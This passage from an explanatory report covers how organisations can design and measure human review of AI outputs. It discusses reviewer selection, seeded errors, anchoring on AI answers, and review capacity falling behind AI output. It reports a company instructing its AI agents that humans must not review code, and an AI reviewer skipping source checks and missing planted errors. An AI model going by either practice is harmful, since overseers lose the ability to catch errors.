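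A random sample has to come out of the same 180 weekly reviews. Moving 18 of them from replies to a sample of unreviewed items would increase losses by at most $432 a week, minus any loss the sample prevents. If the clinicians found no serious errors in the 234 items sampled over 13 weeks, the rate of serious errors among unreviewed items would probably be below about 1.3%, or 1.8% if they notice only 70% of errors.

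Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar ranking on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong. One queue put the most suspicious answers first. The other also took into account how serious the likely error was and how easily somebody could fix it. If reviewers had time for only the top fifth of either queue, almost every answer they checked would be wrong. But about 102 of the wrong answers they found in the second queue would be fixable, compared with about 43 in the first queue.

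No people took part in this test, and fixed rules decided which errors counted as fixable. The second queue also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, including every overstatement of how widely a finding applied. Those errors were hard to repair from the evidence. A clinician who can't repair an answer can still stop it from going out, so a hospital should count withholding an answer as a fix when it estimates the clinician's value.

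### Choosing reviewers by what they can do

People's own descriptions of their expertise can be a poor guide to their accuracy. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had 73 people each read 48 Reddit comments and decide whether "they" meant several people, one particular person or nobody in particular. The 41 crowd workers who had declared skills in "English language" were right 68.5% of the time, and the 25 who had not were right 69.0%. Seven local students, whom Hartmann recruited for doing well in linguistics classes, averaged 80.8%, although nearly all of them spoke English as a second language.

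The students' lead could be due to chance (p = 0.104), and two of them had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. Hartmann suspects that many of the crowd workers did not realise that "English language" meant linguistics. A hospital that asks reviewers whether they have "medical experience" could have the same problem, because a receptionist and a surgeon could both say yes.

Poor selection was also expensive. Hartmann discarded 23 of the 41 crowd workers, keeping only those who had passed an attention check and whose accuracy was in the top half. This raised the cost per 100 usable labels from $41 to $93, compared with $69 for the students.

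But the same filter removed five of the seven students, so it may have rejected some good reviewers. The attention check had only four questions, and anyone who got fewer than two right failed. Someone who normally gets 60% of such questions right would fail about 18% of the time.

A qualification test for AI review should therefore be longer and resemble the job. It should use real outputs of the type being reviewed, both faulty and sound, and provide the documents the reviewer would normally have. The errors should come from the list in the first step, and each kind should be scored separately. Otherwise, a reviewer could pass by catching every spelling mistake but never noticing when a warning sign has been left out.

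With 20 faulty items and a pass mark of 12, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would pass about 89% of the time, and one who catches 40% would pass about 6%. The test should also limit false alarms.

How candidates work may matter too. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts and reviewed the AI's work critically, while novices more often copied its output after a superficial look. But people who worked in ways that preserved their understanding also tended to leave more of the task unfinished, so a test that rewards speed could favour the wrong candidates.

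### Seeded errors

Passing a test doesn't show that somebody stays careful on an ordinary Thursday afternoon. To measure that, an organisation can put seeded errors, meaning known errors that it has planted, into the normal queue:

1. An expert confirms that an output is sound, then adds one error from the list.
2. The altered output enters the queue looking like any other, along with some sound items that the expert has also confirmed.
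3. The organisation records whether the reviewer catches the error, and how many of the sound items they wrongly flag.
4. The system blocks the altered output from going out, whatever the reviewer decides.

If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 seeded errors, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 81%. Catching 140 of 200 gives the same rate with a narrower interval, about 63% to 76%. Fifty errors are enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one, but not to rank two good ones.

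The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many errors reviewers missed. If they catch 70% of errors and found 28 real ones in a month, there were about 40 in total, and they missed about 12. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate alone, the number missed could be anywhere from 7 to 22.

Testing reviewers with planted errors works only if the errors are about as hard to find as real ones, and easy errors are much simpler to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten research papers. The first set was so basic that AI models found almost all of them. To make good errors, the researcher also had to delete text, such as a sentence explaining how the authors had calculated their main measure. In discharge instructions, the equivalent would be removing the line that tells a patient to stop an old medicine.

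Two studies of AI reviewers used methods that would also work for testing human reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type of error and put only a few errors in each paper. In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers saw an original experiment next to an altered one and had to choose the sounder design. After choosing, they learned what the planted flaw was and judged whether it was fair and important. If an expert can't tell which version is worse, the planted flaw may not be a real error.

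Errors from the organisation's records make the most realistic tests, but somebody caught all of them, so they may be easier to spot than the errors reviewers missed. Errors found in the random expert sample are better because no earlier reviewer had noticed them.

Seeding too many errors at once can also distort the result, because reviewers may become more alert than usual. If the hospital reviews 1,000 items a week and 1% are faulty, adding 50 seeded errors in one week raises the share of faulty items to almost 6%. Adding five a week for ten weeks raises it only to about 1.5%.

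It also helps to record whether reviewers opened the source. Lijo planted wrong figures in financial drafts and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review them with a tool for looking up the company's accounts. When the prompt said that 2% of drafts were faulty, the model looked nothing up in three out of four reviews. When it checked every figure, it caught every error. It had missed errors because it didn't look figures up, so being better at recognising errors would not have helped. The experiment did not test people, but a log of which documents human reviewers open could show whether they miss errors because they don't check the source or because they don't recognise the errors when they do.

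*Human review*, from the UK regulator ICO, recommends that organisations log when and why reviewers override an AI and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information.

An approval rate can't replace these tests. A reviewer who approves 97% of items may have rejected all the faulty ones, or may have caught only three in ten of them if 10% of the items were faulty. Someone who rejected 3% at random without reading anything would have the same approval rate.

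Reviewers' agreement with a system proves little about whether the system is right. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials using a prison risk system in Catalonia disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it had rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

### Does judging first help?

Agudo and colleagues also tested whether people do better if they reach their own view before seeing the AI's. The researchers had 150 laypeople in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third.

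In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. But when the first group then saw the AI's answer and could confirm or change their verdict, only 43.2% were right. In the other group, 34.2% were right at the same step, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the AI's wrong answer outright, while more settled on "medium".

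Experts move towards the AI's answer too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw the AI's estimate, and then gave a final one. On average, they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, and apparently further under time pressure. *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary influenced people's opinions of a product more if they saw the summary before customers' reviews rather than after.

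A trial with doctors found no overall benefit from having them answer before they saw the AI's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US physicians work through difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion and revising. The physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI alone scored about as well as either group, and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong.

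These results suggest recording the first judgement and sending disagreements to a second reviewer, instead of letting the first reviewer quietly change their mind. The experiments did not test this arrangement. It suits diagnoses and yes-or-no decisions better than long texts, because a clinician who had already written their own discharge instructions would not need the AI's.

### Other ways to organise the review

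Better evidence supports asking reviewers to explain their decisions. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave 129 university students eight AI suggestions for improving their own proposals. Four were flawed, including one that cited invented research. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones, while those who also had to write a reason accepted 41%.

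The second group also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions (86% against 81%), so they were not simply more suspicious. If rejecting a flawed suggestion counts as a detection and rejecting a sound one as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.3 in the second group and 0.5 in the first. However, many of the students' written reasons were superficial, and some revealed gaps in their knowledge. Reviewers who have to explain hundreds of decisions a week might also start pasting in the same sentence.

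Highlighting doubtful passages may help reviewers correct serious errors. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without highlights, and others saw highlights based on earlier translators' corrections or produced by one of two automatic methods. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors.

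The highlights didn't consistently save time, and many translators found them distracting. Most also thought the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, which doesn't fit the results for the planted errors. With only three translators per condition in each language, the size of the gain is uncertain. Some highlighting methods also left several of the critical errors unmarked, so a reviewer who read only the highlighted words would have missed them. The colour-coded warnings that helped physicians in the trial described earlier carry the same risk.

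The evidence for separate language and domain reviews is indirect. Tallam argues, without testing the claim, that an official knows whether a chatbot has quoted a rule correctly, while a citizen knows whether the instructions are possible to follow.

A second pass is worth paying for only if it costs less than the additional loss it prevents. In the earlier example of translated instructions, a clinician prevented about $40 of loss per item. If a native speaker also reads each item and misses errors independently of the clinician, the two together prevent only about $1.50 more, because the rude forms of address that the native speaker catches cost so little. If there are two passes, the clinician's should probably come last, so that nobody changes the meaning of a sentence by smoothing it after the clinician has approved it.

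Reviewers need the authority to reject an output, because noticing an error doesn't fix it if they can't stop the text. If a reviewer catches 70% of errors but managers overturn half of those correct rejections, the review prevents only 35% of the errors. The ICO expects reviewers to have this authority, but its guidance does not measure how much difference it makes.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, the reviewer must be able to change the outcome before it affects anyone, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*. Having that power isn't enough if nobody uses it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who clicks to reject every candidate that a system has marked red, and it counts those rejections as fully automated.

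### When output grows faster than review

These plans can fail if the amount of AI output grows. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling code changes per engineer. The company almost reached that goal in ten months. By then, AI had written about 90% of the changes.

The number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all changes.

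The typical reviewer had not given up on careful review and still commented on about three changes a month. But nearly all the extra work was either reviewed by AI or approved without comment. Approval without comment isn't always careless, since some changes don't need any.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company did not reverse a larger share of accepted changes, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. The automatic reviewers may have worked well, but these measures would not detect undiscovered security holes or code that is hard to maintain.

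Other evidence suggests that how often humans review code changes depends on how people use AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Humans reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis limited the influence of a few prolific contributors. For "fleet operators", who appear to run many AI agents at once, the rate was below 30%.

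Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) blamed their heavier workload on more and larger changes, and on authors who did not look after their own code. Some companies have stopped using human review. The software firm StrongDM, for example, tells its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

An organisation should decide in advance what happens when reviewers can't keep up. If the hospital's output tripled to 360 discharge instructions a week, 30 hours of review would cover only half of them. The hospital could buy more clinicians' time, make some texts wait, or send some without a clinician's review. If it does none of these, the clinicians may spend five minutes on each instruction instead of ten, and nobody will know how much they miss.

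*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes limiting how much work can reach reviewers in fields where mistakes have very serious consequences. It acknowledges that such limits have drawbacks for fairness and privacy, and recommends them only where superficial review would do great harm. In a simple version of this, the hospital could use AI to generate only as many discharge instructions as clinicians can check, and have staff write the rest.

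### Where future reviewers will come from

People often learn to recognise bad work by doing junior work and having somebody correct it. In Business Today, a partner at the consulting firm KPMG in India warns that companies are automating the work through which credit analysts and claims specialists developed their judgement, while relying on experienced people to oversee the AI. Hartmann has the same worry about student research assistants.

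The argument is plausible, but neither source shows that the supply of experts has fallen. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that existing experts may lose skill when they use AI, which is a different problem from having no successors. Companies may also need fewer reviewers as AI improves. In Hartmann's study, the model Kimi K3 was right 94.5% of the time, and only one of the 73 people, a student, did better.

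Even so, people who made mistakes in that study also improved it. Many labelled "everyone" and "no one" differently from the instructions, which led Hartmann to discover that the instructions were inconsistent. The AI models generally just followed the instructions, so the inconsistency could have gone unnoticed if only AI had done the labelling.

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) treats training the reviewer as one of the benefits of review. A review can also correct an error and provide feedback that improves the AI, so the most useful review today may not be the one that builds the most expertise. The ranking by loss avoided per minute leaves out training and feedback. Under that ranking, the best clinician would always get the most dangerous discharge instructions, and a junior doctor might never see any.

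A hospital can set aside time for a clinician to go over a junior doctor's reviews. In the example, if the clinician spends an hour a week on this instead of checking six replies to patients, the hospital forgoes checks that would have prevented about $144 in losses each week, or roughly $7,500 a year. Seeded errors are good practice material because the clinician can show the junior doctor exactly what they missed.
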